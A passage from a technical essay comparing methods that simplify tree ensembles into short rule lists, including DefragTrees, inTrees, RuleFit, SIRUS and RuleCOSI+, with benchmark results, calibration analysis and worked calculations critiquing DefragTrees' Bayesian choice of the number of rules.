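| inTrees | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.775 | 13.7 | 35.3 | 2.4 | 14.5 |
| DefragTrees | 0.537 | 0.729 | 0.644 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

DefragTrees produced by far the shortest lists, about three rules, and was the fastest of the four simplification methods. But its macro-F1 was only about two thirds of the decision tree's, and it disagreed with the forest on almost a quarter of the test cases, compared with about one in eleven for RuleCOSI+. Among the five readable methods, it had the lowest macro-F1 on all 23 datasets for both kinds of ensemble (average rank 5.00). RCProb was statistically significantly better than DefragTrees in macro-F1, fidelity and log-loss for both kinds of ensemble.

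DefragTrees did better at giving probabilities that matched its accuracy. On average, across both kinds of ensemble, it gave its predicted class a probability of 72.3% and was right 71.7% of the time. RCProb was overconfident, with an average probability of 91.0% and an accuracy of 86.1%. DefragTrees had the lowest calibration error, the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, although the differences among the five methods weren't statistically significant. Its probabilities were well calibrated mainly because they were low. A model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a log-loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and DefragTrees did only slightly better, at 0.656 and 0.644.

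The high log-losses of the decision tree and RuleCOSI+ come from the opposite fault, overconfidence. Over 70% of RuleCOSI+'s non-default rules gave a probability of exactly 1. Obregon replaced zero probabilities with 10⁻¹⁵ before taking logarithms, so each mistake made with full confidence has a loss of 34.5, and a model that makes such mistakes on 5% of cases has a log-loss of at least 1.7. RCProb reduced this problem and used fewer rules, with no statistically detectable loss of macro-F1. In a separate experiment on six datasets, rescaling RuleCOSI+'s probabilities with held-out data reduced its log-loss on forests from 1.139 to 0.290, close to RCProb's 0.248. A poor log-loss in the tables therefore doesn't mean that the rules separate the classes badly.

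DefragTrees' rules also overlapped less than those from the other extraction methods. Cases that satisfied at least one rule satisfied about 1.5 rules on average, compared with 3 to 5 for the other three methods.

### Reasons to doubt the low scores

Obregon designed RCProb and, with a colleague, RuleCOSI+, and so had a reason to make them look good. Even careful researchers tend to know their own methods best and tune them well. *RuleCOSI+* (2023) reports in its abstract slightly lower average classification errors than the original ensembles for most of the algorithms tested. In the 2026 benchmark, RuleCOSI+ had a lower macro-F1 than the ensembles, so a method's results can vary considerably between evaluations. But DefragTrees was far behind the decision tree and inTrees, neither of which is Obregon's method.

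Obregon also tuned the methods unevenly, trying 18 settings each for RCProb and RuleCOSI+, 15 for the decision tree and six for DefragTrees (three caps on the number of rules, each with 50 or 100 iterations). The listed settings don't include the number of restarts, which can also matter. But inTrees reached a macro-F1 of 0.778 on forests with only four settings. More tuning might help DefragTrees, but it seems unlikely to close a gap of almost 0.3.

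The benchmark may also have changed how DefragTrees predicts. The fitted model assigns a case to the most probable region, but to count overlaps, Obregon converted every method's output into an ordered list in which the first matching rule applies. If the predictions also came from such a list, some would differ from the fitted model's, but only for cases that satisfy more than one rule.

Macro-F1 penalizes models that ignore rare classes, and a list of three rules can easily ignore them. Four of the five datasets with more than two classes have at least four, so three rules can't predict every class there. But this explains only part of the low scores. In 12 of the 18 two-class datasets, the larger class is less than twice the size of the smaller, and DefragTrees came last on those too. It also did poorly on plain accuracy, which doesn't give extra weight to rare classes. Going by the class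 sizes, always predicting the most common class would be right on about 62.5% of cases, averaged over the 23 datasets. DefragTrees was right on 71.7% and RCProb on 86.1%, so DefragTrees achieved only about 40% of RCProb's gain over that baseline.

The benchmark's most serious limitation is that it didn't compare methods at equal size. The decision tree had 28 leaves on average and DefragTrees had three rules, so much of the gap between them may be due to DefragTrees' smaller size. In the 2017 experiments, DefragTrees tended to have smaller errors than a tree with four leaves, although it often used more than four rules.

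But brevity can't be the whole explanation. On the credit dataset, where DefragTrees also ranked last, RuleCOSI+ reached a macro-F1 of 0.990 when simplifying forests, with an average of only 3.4 rules, including the default.

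## Is the number of rules it chooses the right one?

In Obregon's 2026 benchmark, DefragTrees returned about three rules on average, and they predicted poorly. Three rules could still be the right number if the data didn't support a longer list. Hara and Hayashi say that Bayesian model selection chooses the number and that "there are no tuning parameters" in their method. Their formula scores any division of the data into regions, so we can calculate which divisions score highest without running the code.

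The numbers below are calculated from that formula, not taken from experiments. Unless stated otherwise, they assume 1,000 points spread evenly over a unit square, two equally common classes, and an ensemble with L = 1,000 splits, 500 on each feature, with thresholds evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each point belongs entirely to one region, so the entropy term is zero. Gains and penalties are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gain of one nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable.

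### The inputs outweigh the output

Suppose one region covers the whole square and we cut it in half at x₁ = 0.5. Four parts of the score change.

- The penalty weight ω is (2 + 1,000 + 1)/2 = 501.5. One region of 1,000 points costs 501.5 × ln 1,001, or 3,465 nats. Two regions of 500 cost 2 × 501.5 × ln 501, or 6,235, so the cut adds 2,770.
- If the cut separates the classes perfectly, the probability of each label rises from 1/2 to 1. That gains 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats, the most that a two-class output can gain.
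- The share α falls from 1 to 1/2 for every point, which loses 693 nats.
- For a threshold at b, a fraction 1 − b of the points answer yes, and the average cost per point is −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b). Averaged over evenly spaced thresholds, this is 1/2, so the 500 splits on x₁ cost 250 nats per point. After the cut, half of those thresholds lie outside each region and their answers are certain, while the rest still cost 1/2 on average. The cost falls to 125 nats per point, a gain of 125,000 in total.

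The cut therefore raises the score by about 121,500 nats when the labels are pure noise and by about 122,200 when it separates them perfectly, so the labels hardly matter. In classification, the gain from the labels can never exceed the loss from the shares, because a point's region can't carry more information about its label than it takes to specify the region. Any support for a second region has to come from the answers to the splits.

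The score also keeps rising after the first cut when every label is the same, although one rule is then the right answer. Among grids of equal boxes, it peaks at six by six, or 36 regions. That is far above the suggested cap of ten, so a perfect search would stop because of the cap.

Hara and Hayashi could answer that real thresholds aren't evenly spaced. Trees split where the output changes, so the answers already contain information about the output. If every threshold in their checkerboard problem were exactly at 0.5, the score would be highest for the four true regions. But a fully grown forest also splits to isolate mislabelled points, which puts some thresholds elsewhere. Suppose a fraction g of the thresholds is evenly spread and the rest are at 0.5. Cutting one of the four true regions in half then gains 15,625 × g nats from the inputs and loses 2,253 from the penalty and shares,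 so it raises the score whenever g is above about 0.14.

The output can also have more influence in regression, where the gain from fitting it has no fixed limit. But even a cut that reduced the standard deviation of the outputs tenfold would gain 1,000 × ln 10, or 2,303 nats, less than the penalty of 2,770.

One example in the *defragTrees* documentation seems to show the kind of cut the calculation predicts. Scikit-learn's boosted trees led to five rules, while the other two ensembles gave four. Two of the five cover overlapping parts of the same quarter of the square, and their outputs, 0.007650 and 0.009781, are too close for the distinction to help a reader. This is a single run, though, and an imperfect search could also have produced the extra rule.

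### Counting the same evidence many times

The gain of 125,000 nats depends on treating the 500 answers about x₁ as independent. Together they only identify which of 501 intervals contains the point. Each interval has probability 1/501, so the correct negative log-likelihood is ln 501, or 6.2 nats per point, rather than 250. Cutting the region in half reduces this by ln 2 per point, or 693 nats over all the points, which cancels the loss from the shares. With the correct probability, cutting evenly spread inputs therefore gains nothing, and only the labels can justify a cut. The independence assumption makes the input gain about 180 times too large.

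It also inflates the penalty. Each region has 1,000 free probabilities, although a box on two features needs only four edges. If we count four edges, two class probabilities and one share, the penalty for the cut is about 19 nats instead of 2,770. This count is rough because Laplace's method assumes smooth parameters, and the edges jump between thresholds. With the smaller penalty, though, the 693 nats gained by perfectly separating the labels would easily justify the cut, while a useless cut would lose about 19 nats.

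The naive Bayes classifier also wrongly assumes independence, but it often picks the right class because exaggerating the evidence seldom changes which class is most probable. For the same reason, DefragTrees may assign points to sensible regions once K is fixed. Choosing K is different because it depends on the size of the gain as well as on which region fits best.

### The size of the forest changes the answer

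In the calculation for the same cut at x₁ = 0.5, a larger forest does not lead to fewer rules, even though the penalty weight grows with L.

| Splits in the ensemble (L) | Gain from the inputs | Added penalty | Largest gain from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,500 | 285 | 693 |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | 2,770 | 693 |
| 10,000 | 1,250,000 | 27,600 | 693 |

The input gain and the penalty grow together, so their balance barely changes, but the relative weight of the labels shrinks. Adding an exact copy of every tree to a forest changes none of its predictions, but it halves the labels' influence on the choice of K. Removing duplicate thresholds would solve this for exact copies, but not for thousands of thresholds that differ in the third decimal.

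L ranged from 350 to 15,750 in the 2026 benchmark if every tree was full. Obregon chose the number and depth of the trees to make the ensemble accurate, but these settings also changed the criterion used to choose the number of rules.

K would probably settle as forests grow, because the balance between inputs and penalty becomes stable, but the number it settled at would reflect the inputs and the thresholds.

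### Certain answers break the approximation

A rule gets a condition only when a fitted probability is exactly 0 or 1. Hara and Hayashi derive the penalty with Laplace's method, which needs a finite second derivative at the best setting. Their formula for this derivative contains 1/η² and 1/(1 − η)², which become infinite at 0 and 1, yet they treat the term as a constant. Hayashi and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case because it also assumes a finite second derivative.

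The exact integral shows how large the error is. If all N_k points in a region answer yes and the prior on η is uniform, the marginal likelihood of the answers is

∫ η^(N_k) dη = 1/(N_k + 1).

Each certain answer should add ln(N_k + 1) nats to the penalty, twice the ½ ln(N_k + 1) it adds now. For 500 points, the correct amount is 6.2 nats instead of 3.1. After the cut at x₁ = 0.5, each half has 250 certain answers, so the correction raises the penalty from 2,770 to about 4,300.

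This fault matters less than the others. The corrected penalty is still tiny next to 125,000, and although the derivation is invalid, its result is close to what a reasonable prior would have given. With the Beta(½, ½) prior, which favours values close to 0 and 1 and so suits regions that are supposed to become boxes, the exact penalty is about ½ ln N_k + 0.57. The exact integrals are simple enough to use directly.

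### The search can delete regions too early

The ten-point example earlier showed that the E-step can have two best solutions, although Hara and Hayashi call it concave. The curvature shows how often this can happen. If two regions have N₁ and N₂ points and we move a little of every point's membership from one to the other, the sign of the curvature is that of

ω/(N₁ + 1)² + ω/(N₂ + 1)² − 1/N₁ − 1/N₂.

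The ω terms come from the penalty and the other two from the entropy. A positive value means the problem isn't concave there. For two regions of 500 points each, the value is positive once ω exceeds 501²/500, or about 502. For regions of 1 and 999 points, it is positive from about ω = 4, which ω exceeds as soon as the ensemble has six splits. This second case is enough to refute the claim. With the usual starting number of ten regions, and 100 points in each, even the equal division becomes unstable above ω = 102, or about 200 splits.

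Suppose two regions with equal shares fit the same 200 points equally well, and random starting values give them 110 and 90 expected points. With ω = 501.5, the exponential factor for the larger region is 2.7 times that for the smaller. One update makes the sizes 146 and 54, and the next makes them about 199 and 1. DefragTrees repeats these updates until they converge, deletes the nearly empty regions, and then re-estimates the parameters of those that remain. A region can therefore be deleted because it started slightly smaller by chance, before its parameters are re-estimated from its points.

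The convex penalty also lets the method remove surplus regions, and restarts give other regions a chance. Differences in fit can protect a region, as one nat among 1,000 factors would offset the disadvantage in the first update. But early deletion could explain why the tutorial's 20 runs, which started from ten regions, ended with one to three rules, even though the formula favours dozens of regions in the evenly spread case.

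### Training error makes the final choice

Hara and Hayashi choose among the restarts by training error alone. Extra regions usually lower training error, so this step tends to favour longer lists and works against the penalty. When classes are unbalanced, training error may not distinguish the runs at all, as in the tutorial, where 20 runs tied.

Yet choosing among runs by training error may be the most useful step in the procedure. If the score depends almost entirely on the inputs, the run with the highest score would be the one that best describes the inputs. Training error depends directly on the output, and ten regions fitted to thousands of points can't overfit much. Error on held-out data would be safer. Either way, the claim of no tuning doesn't hold, because the cap, the number of restarts, the threshold for deleting a region and the size of the ensemble can all affect the answer.

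### An experiment to separate the faults

Obregon's benchmark can't show whether DefragTrees predicted poorly because its score favours bad rules or because its search misses good ones. The most informative test would compute the score of a rule list that is known to predict well. RuleCOSI+'s short list for the credit data would work, because all its rules are built from the ensemble's own splits. The test would assign each training point to the rule that applies to it, use the M-step averages as the probabilities, and compare the resulting score with that of DefragTrees' own solution. A lower score for the accurate list would mean that the criterion is at fault, while a higher one would mean that the search missed a better solution.

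Two easier checks would help. One is to shuffle the labels, keep the same splits and run DefragTrees again. A criterion that depended on the output would then choose one rule, but according to the calculations, DefragTrees would find almost the same regions as before. The other is to fit exactly 15 rules with ordinary EM, using an option in the *defragTrees* code. If these rules predicted about as well as a 15-leaf tree, the main problem would be the choice of K. If they were still much worse, the problem would be the regions.

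### Scoring only the labels

Other Bayesian methods avoid most of these faults by leaving the inputs out of the score. *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) fits a set of rules that all predict the positive class, so overlaps between them do no harm. A case that satisfies none of the rules is classified as negative. One rule predicts that a driver will accept a coffee-house coupon if the driver visits coffee houses at least once a month, isn't going anywhere urgent and has no children in the car. The method learns its rules from the data rather than from an ensemble.

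The likelihood depends only on the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Wang and colleagues treat the probability that a positive prediction is correct and the probability that a negative prediction is correct as unknown, and average over both with beta priors. The result has an exact formula, as with the coin of unknown bias, so it needs no Laplace approximation. It also has no factor for the inputs.

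The size of the rule set depends on the prior, and they offer two versions. One draws the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, then the length of each rule, then its conditions, so the user states the expected number and length in advance. The other groups candidate rules by length and gives each group its own probability of selection. In their simulations, the settings for this second prior give the first rule from a group of 5,000 candidates a penalty of ln 9,999, or 9.2 nats. With 500 cases in each class and their settings for the likelihood, a rule that corrects the last missed positive gains 7.3 nats, which is too little to justify adding it. A rule that corrects the last two gains 13.9 nats, which is enough, so the labels determine whether the rule is added. (These figures are again calculations from the published formulas.)

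The search looks for the single most probable rule set instead of averaging over possible K values. Wang and colleagues prove that every rule in that set must cover some minimum number of cases, which limits how many rules it can have. The limit tightens whenever the search finds a better set, so the algorithm can discard more candidates.

In one simulation, 20 random rules generated the labels, and the method searched 5,000 candidate rules with at most seven conditions each. It returned about 12 rules on average and was slightly less accurate as a result, with a larger loss when there were more features. It chose fewer than 20 rules because the prior favours short lists, and users must decide how strong that preference should be.

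### Keeping the reader's preferences out of the prior

Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, object to using the prior to favor short rules. They argue that a prior should express beliefs about how the data arose, and that mixing in the reader's preference for short rules doesn't guarantee a good trade-off between accuracy and length.

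They fit an accurate reference model first, with no limit on its complexity, and then look for a small tree that imitates it. In most of their experiments, the reference is BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), a sum of many small trees with a prior on their shape. They choose the small tree by minimising

divergence from the reference model's predictions + α × number of leaves.

Here α is the penalty for each leaf and is unrelated to the shares in DefragTrees. The algorithm grows a large tree, prunes it step by step, and chooses α by five-fold cross-validation. Because the tree learns from the reference model's predictions and not from noisy labels, it can overfit only by following the reference model too closely, which makes it larger but not less faithful. Cross-validation may therefore give little reason to stop at a readable size. In their main comparison with other methods, Afrabandpey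 and colleagues fixed the size at 10 or 15 leaves.

On baseball salaries, their 10-leaf tree had an average error of 755, compared with 1,020 for a born-again tree of about 15 leaves and 783 for Node Harvest with about 36 nodes. On car fuel consumption, a 28-leaf born-again tree was slightly better than their 15-leaf tree (3.39 against 3.43), but the difference wasn't significant. Their reference model was BART, while the other two methods simplified random forests, so the comparison reflects the quality of the reference model as well as the quality of the simplification. They left out DefragTrees because adapting it to BART would have taken considerable work.

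They also compared their trees with trees fitted directly to the data, on seven datasets with 50 runs each. Their trees were more accurate at almost every size, but the difference wasn't significant for the smallest trees, since a tree with a few leaves can't closely fit either the data or the reference. DefragTrees usually works in this range of small sizes.

### Choosing a size by the loss it causes

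Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, also fit a flexible model first, but they keep its uncertainty. A Bayesian fit gives many draws, each a complete prediction function that is plausible given the data. For every draw, they find the closest function in some simple class, such as linear functions of six features. The collection of simple functions shows how certain each part of the summary is. The method uses the data only once, in the first fit, so trying summaries of many sizes doesn't invalidate the uncertainty estimates.

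Two numbers measure how much is lost at each summary size. The summary R², which is fidelity for regression, is the share of the variation in the full model's predictions that the summary reproduces. The other, φ, is roughly how much wider prediction intervals become if the summary replaces the full model. In a crime dataset with 47 observations and 15 features, a six-feature summary reproduced about 95% of the variation and widened the intervals by about 5%, so Woody and colleagues recommend reporting six features.

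The diagnostics can also show what a summary lacks. In a simulation with an interaction between two features, a summary that treated every feature separately reached an R² of 61%. Adding the true interaction raised it to about 96%. Over up to 1,000 repetitions, the true interaction gave the largest improvement 98.9% of the time. Woody and colleagues suggest Bayesian tree ensembles as a possible first model, but their worked examples use smooth functions (linear models and Gaussian processes), so it remains unclear how well this works for choosing a number of rules.

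The calculation would carry over easily. In the household-income survey, R² was 0.55 for the boosted trees, 0.50 for the ten extracted rules and 0.28 for the four-leaf tree. If the ensemble's errors are a fair measure of the noise, φ is about 5% for the ten rules (√(0.50/0.45) − 1) and about 26% for the four-leaf tree (√(0.72/0.45) − 1). Judging whether having six fewer rules justifies the wider intervals is easier than choosing a prior or interpreting a penalty of 2,770 nats.

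*Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends the approach to densities and clusters, which brings it closer to the mixture model inside DefragTrees. The method projects the whole posterior of a model with too many components onto a lower-dimensional summary with credible bounds. For regression, Woody and colleagues leave the last step, deciding how much loss is acceptable, to the user.

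## How do other methods choose rules from the trees?

DefragTrees takes only thresholds from the ensemble and fits new regions. Most other methods choose from the rules already in the trees. They differ mainly in what sets the number of rules, which can be a penalty on the rules' weights, a threshold on how good or how common a rule must be, or an explicit limit.

### Sparse weights

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, turns every rule into a new feature. The feature r_j(x) equals the rule's output if x meets its conditions and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues give the objective as minimising

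Σ_n (y_n − Σ_j β_j r_j(x_n))² + λ Σ_j |β_j|.

The first part is the squared error against the true outcomes. The second is the lasso penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of each weight β_j and sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose two rules never apply to the same case and would get weights of 3 and 0.4 without a penalty. If λ is large enough to shrink each weight by up to 0.5, the weights become 2.5 and 0, and the second rule drops out. The number of rules kept therefore depends on λ.

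The lasso also shrinks the weights of important rules and tends to keep extra rules to compensate. FIRE, a 2023 method by Liu and Mazumder, uses a penalty that levels off for large weights, so it can remove weak rules while barely shrinking the weights of strong ones.

Node Harvest, which Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2010, averages rules instead of adding them up. If μ_g is the average outcome of the training rows in node g, the method solves a quadratic program, which means it minimises a squared error under linear constraints:

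minimise Σ_n (y_n − Σ_g w_g μ_g I(x_n in g))², with every w_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g w_g I(x_n in g) = 1 for every training row n.

Node Harvest weights the nodes so that, for each training row, the weights of the nodes that contain it add up to 1. If a household is in two selected nodes with average incomes of $60,000 and $90,000 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the prediction is $69,000. The constraints force many weights to zero, so the user doesn't have to set the number of rules, but in Hara and Hayashi's experiments Node Harvest often kept dozens of them.

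Sources disagree about whether these two methods can select short rules. Liu and colleagues write that the rules keep the full depth of the trees, so an ensemble of depth 5 gives rules with five conditions. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *Forest-ORE*, describe both methods as choosing from all the nodes, including internal ones. That would make short rules available, because a path that stops at an internal node is a short rule. Which description is right affects how much credit the next method deserves for its results.

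### A budget for rules and conditions

Liu and colleagues treat every node of every tree as a candidate rule. A rule that ends at an internal node is a shortened version of the rules below it, so choosing nodes can reduce both the number of rules and their length.

For node j and training row n, M_nj is the average outcome of the node's training rows if row n is among them, and 0 otherwise. The outcomes are centred first, so that their overall average is 0. A variable z_j is 1 if the method keeps the rule and 0 if not, and w_j is the rule's weight. The method minimises

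½ Σ_n (y_n − Σ_j w_j M_nj)² + (1/2γ) Σ_j w_j²

subject to four constraints:

- Keeping a node excludes all its descendants in the same tree.
- The total cost of the kept rules, Σ_j a_j z_j, is at most K.
- A rule that isn't kept has weight 0.
- Each z_j is either 0 or 1.

For example, if the nodes of a depth-2 tree are numbered 1 to 7, top to bottom and left to right, keeping node 4 gives a rule with two conditions. Keeping node 3 gives a rule with one condition and excludes nodes 6 and 7 below it. The second part of the objective, a ridge penalty, mainly makes the problem easier to solve, but it can also improve predictions when the data are noisy.

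Each rule j uses an amount a_j of the budget K, and the choice of a_j determines what K limits. If a_j is 1 for every rule, K is the maximum number of rules. If a_j is the rule's depth, K limits the total number of conditions, so a budget of 12 allows twelve rules with one condition each or four with three each. The third option is to set a_j to the number of distinct features in the rule. Liu and colleagues compared all three on an ensemble of 500 trees of depth 5, trained on wind data. Accuracy was similar, but using depth gave shorter rules and using the number of features gave models with fewer features.

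By default, these methods measure complexity by counting rules. The number of conditions may be a better measure for a reader, because someone using a weighted sum has to check every rule for each case.

### Finding the best set, and the regularisation path

A formula gives the best weights for any given set of rules, but choosing the set is difficult. There are about 10^45 ways to choose 20 rules from 1,500 nodes, before considering which nodes exclude each other.

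Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm avoids trying every set of rules. If the z_j may take fractional values, the lowest achievable loss is a convex function of them, so every tangent plane lies on or below it. The algorithm starts by computing the loss and the tangent plane for one valid set of rules. It then finds the valid set at which the highest of the planes so far is as low as possible. The height of that plane there is a lower bound on the loss of every valid set. The algorithm computes the true loss of the new set, adds its tangent plane and repeats the search. When the true loss equals the lower bound, no better set can exist.

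Choosing 20 rules took 1.7 seconds with 1,000 rows and 1,500 nodes, and almost an hour with 10,000 rows and 10,000 nodes. The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK did not finish any of the 12 test problems within three hours.

The right budget is rarely obvious in advance, so Liu and colleagues recommend computing a regularisation path, the sequence of models produced by varying the penalty or the budget. A faster approximate algorithm computes this path by replacing the budget with a penalty on each unit that would count towards it, and improving one tree's selection at a time while holding the others fixed. It repeats this for 50 penalty values, starting each run from the previous solution. For 500 trees with about 100,000 nodes and 10,000 rows, computing the whole path took four minutes.

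On the wind data, accuracy on new data rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. Unlike DefragTrees, the path leaves the choice of K to the user, but it shows how much accuracy each additional rule would add. A user who chooses K this way needs separate data for the final test, because the chosen model's accuracy will otherwise look slightly too high.

### What the error bound covers

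Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the prediction error. They assume that each outcome is the value of an unknown function plus normal noise with variance σ². With high probability, the extracted model's mean squared distance from that function is then at most a constant times the sum of three parts:

- the lowest error, including the ridge penalty, that any selection from the same trees within the same budget could achieve;
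- σ² × r, the cost of having to choose the rules from noisy data;
- a small term that depends on how certain the bound should be.

If the budget counts rules, r = K D ln(e N p) / N, where D is the maximum depth of the trees, N the number of rows and p the number of features. If it counts conditions or features, D drops out. For 10 rules of depth 6, with 4,000 rows and 15,000 features as in the household-income survey, r is about 0.28. With a budget of 10 conditions, it is about 0.05. Ten rules with six conditions each would need a budget of 60 conditions, which gives r of about 0.28 again, so counting conditions improves the bound only if short rules are good enough.

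The bound accounts for using the same data to grow the trees and make the selection, which is usually hard to do. But its constant is unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate an error figure. It concerns accuracy rather than fidelity, and only at the inputs of the training rows. It also requires the exact optimum or a solution with a known, small gap from it. Liu and colleagues used the approximate algorithm for their accuracy experiments, so the bound doesn't cover those results.

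### Results for the estimator

The main experiment used 25 regression datasets and boosted ensembles with depths of 3, 5 and 7. Liu and colleagues extracted 10 to 25 rules and compared their method's held-out R² with that of four other methods that shorten ensembles, including RuleFit and FIRE. At depth 3, their R² was about 8% higher than that of FIRE, the strongest competitor. The gain was about 20% at depth 5 and 50% at depth 7. These are relative gains, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 counts as 50%. The gap grew with depth because the competitors had to use long rules. A version of RuleFit that could choose internal nodes might have done better. DefragTrees was not in the comparison.

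Keeping only ten rules lowered R² by a median of about 10% relative to the full ensemble. The household-income example is typical, with R² falling 9%, from 0.55 with all 32,000 rules to 0.50 with ten. The four-leaf tree's R² of 0.28 is a weaker comparison than it looks, because each household gets its prediction from just one leaf.

Liu and colleagues predicted how long 21,023 intensive-care admissions would last, using 217 measurements from the first 24 hours. Ten rules reached an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for 1,000 boosted trees, 0.21 for a single tree and 0.19 for lasso regression. They print the rules as a scorecard, which tells the reader how many days to add or subtract for each rule that applies.

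For example, a ventilated patient outside the cardiac surgery unit might have 12 diagnosis codes, 15 readings of breath volume and moderate ventilator pressure, and have had no non-invasive ventilation. If the patient meets three of the ten rules, worth +2.93, +2.35 and −1.82 days, the predicted stay is 3.46 days longer than average. This is easy to calculate, but even the full ensemble leaves about two thirds of the variation in length of stay unexplained.

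### Pruning and ranking rules one at a time

*Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (Deng, 2014) introduced inTrees, a framework and R package that produces an ordered list of rules instead of a weighted sum. The first rule that applies gives the prediction, so the reader doesn't have to add up numbers. inTrees takes only the conditions from the trees. Each rule predicts the most common class, or the average outcome, among all the training rows that meet its conditions. Like DefragTrees in its documented examples, inTrees therefore learns from the labels and not from the ensemble's predictions.

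inTrees measures each rule in three ways. Frequency is the share of training rows that meet the conditions. Error is the share of those rows that the rule gets wrong, or the mean squared error in regression. Length is the number of conditions.

The method then tries to shorten each rule by removing one condition at a time. It compares the error without the condition, E₋, to the current error E₀:

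relative increase = (E₋ − E₀) / max(E₀, s),

where s is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the increase is below a threshold such as 0.05, the condition goes. Deng gives the example of a rule with three conditions and an error of 0.10. Without the third condition the error would be 0.20, an increase of 100%, so that condition stays. Without the second it would be 0.104, an increase of 4%, so inTrees removes it. Without the first it would then be 0.30, so that one stays too.

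Rules with no training errors are harder to shorten. In the R package, s is one millionth, so a rise in error from 0 to 0.001 counts as a 1,000-fold increase. Such a rule can lose a condition only if the shorter rule also makes no errors. A long rule that makes no errors on a few rows by chance can stay long, unless the user measures the error on separate data or adds a correction for small samples.

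Many of the remaining rules are nearly the same. To remove duplicates, inTrees builds a table with one column per rule, showing which rows meet its conditions, and trains a regularised random forest on it. This kind of forest discounts the benefit of splitting on a column it hasn't used before. The discount factor for rule j is

λ_j = λ₀ × (1 − γ × length of rule j / length of the longest rule).

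With λ₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the longest rule keeps half its benefit, and a rule a third as long keeps 83%. The method adds a new rule only if this reduced benefit is still greater than that of any rule already in use, so λ₀ and γ limit how many rules it keeps.

In its last step, inTrees builds the list by repeatedly picking the rule with the lowest error, removing the rows it covers and recalculating the errors of the other rules. It stops when no rule does better than predicting the most common class among the remaining rows. In Deng's example, a coach picks 10 of 20 players, and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is picked. A forest trained on 100 such games gave 1,835 distinct sets of conditions. inTrees reduced them to two rules and a default. The rules predict a win if player 2 is picked without player 1, or player 1 without player 2, and the default predicts a loss.

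Picking the rule with the lowest error first can put exceptions at the top of the list. For example, a perfect rule that covers 1% of the rows comes before a rule that covers half of them with an error of 1%. Deng compared inTrees with a standard decision tree on 20 datasets and found inTrees significantly more accurate on 13 and significantly less accurate on five. In the 2026 benchmark, however, a tuned decision tree had a higher average macro-F1 than inTrees.

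### Keeping the rules that many trees share

SIRUS, a method by Clément Bénard and colleagues, keeps the rules that occur most often in a random forest. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) describe its steps in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*. The forest may split a feature only at a fixed set of quantiles, such as its deciles. Otherwise, one tree might split income at $50,100 and another at $50,300, and the two rules would count as different. SIRUS then keeps the rules whose frequency across the trees exceeds a threshold p₀, which determines the number of rules. For classification it averages the rules' predictions, and for regression it weights them with ridge regression.

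SIRUS is designed to be stable, so a small change in the data should not change its list of rules much. The Dice–Sørensen index measures this by comparing the lists fitted to two different samples. It is twice the number of rules the lists share, divided by the total number of rules in both. If one list has ten rules, the other has eight and they share six, the index is 12/18, or 0.67. Stability matters to anyone who has to explain a model that is refitted every month. But a rule's frequency in the trees doesn't measure its accuracy, and several common rules can describe almost the same cases. Bonasera and Carrizosa also note that SIRUS can't handle more than two classes.

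### Merging rules across trees

All the methods so far keep rules from single trees or shorten them. RuleCOSI+ combines rules from different trees, in steps that Obregon describes:

1. Turn every path from the root to a leaf into a rule, and simplify the rules of the first tree.
2. Pair each rule in the current list with each rule of the next tree, and join their conditions. For example, "x₁ > 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 5" and "x₁ > 0.5 and x₃ > 2" become "x₁ > 0.5, x₂ ≤ 5 and x₃ > 2".
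3. Discard combinations that cover too few training rows or whose precision on those rows is too low.
4. Order the rest, keep the first that passes both thresholds, remove the rows it covers, and repeat with the remaining rows.
5. Remove conditions from the surviving rules as long as a pessimistic estimate of their error improves.
6. Keep the better of the old and new lists, and go on to the next tree.
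7. After the last tree, add a default rule for the rows that no rule covers.

The second step is the overlap operation that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada used to count an ensemble's regions. Repeating it over all the trees without pruning would produce every region. RuleCOSI+ prunes after each tree, so the list never grows that large. The coverage and precision thresholds and the setting for the pessimistic estimate determine the number of rules.

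The pessimistic estimate is the upper end of a confidence interval for the rule's error. For a rule with no errors on N rows, the estimate is z²/(N + z²), where z depends on the chosen confidence level. At one of the levels Obregon tested, z² is about 1.32, so a rule with no errors on five rows has an estimated error of 21%. A rule with three errors on 33 rows has an estimated error of about 17%. RuleCOSI+ would therefore remove a condition from the first rule if the result were the second rule.

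But the probability that RuleCOSI+ prints next to a rule is just the share of the rule's training rows that belong to the predicted class, with no such caution applied. For the five-row rule, it is 100%.

### A rule backed by five patients

Obregon gives an example of such a rule from a dataset on treating warts by freezing. The training set had 72 patients, and the treatment succeeded for 39 of them. One of the rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from a boosted ensemble predicts success for certain types of wart with an area above 15 and up to 25 square millimetres. The rule covered five patients, all treated successfully, and its reported probability of success was 1.000.

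Five successes out of five is weak evidence. If the true success rate for such patients were 80%, this would happen a third of the time. Even at the overall rate of 54%, it would happen about once in 21 tries. A search through hundreds of small groups would therefore find several groups with only successes by luck, and RuleCOSI+ prefers rules with high precision. Obregon considers this selection effect a plausible cause of the overconfidence, though the experiments don't test it separately.

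All six rules in that list, apart from the default, had a probability of 1.000. Of the 18 patients held out for testing, 17 met at least one of these rules, and the rules were right for 14 of those 17.

RCProb keeps the structure of RuleCOSI+ but calculates the probabilities by mixing two estimates. The calculation below uses the five-patient rule, with made-up values where the real ones aren't known.

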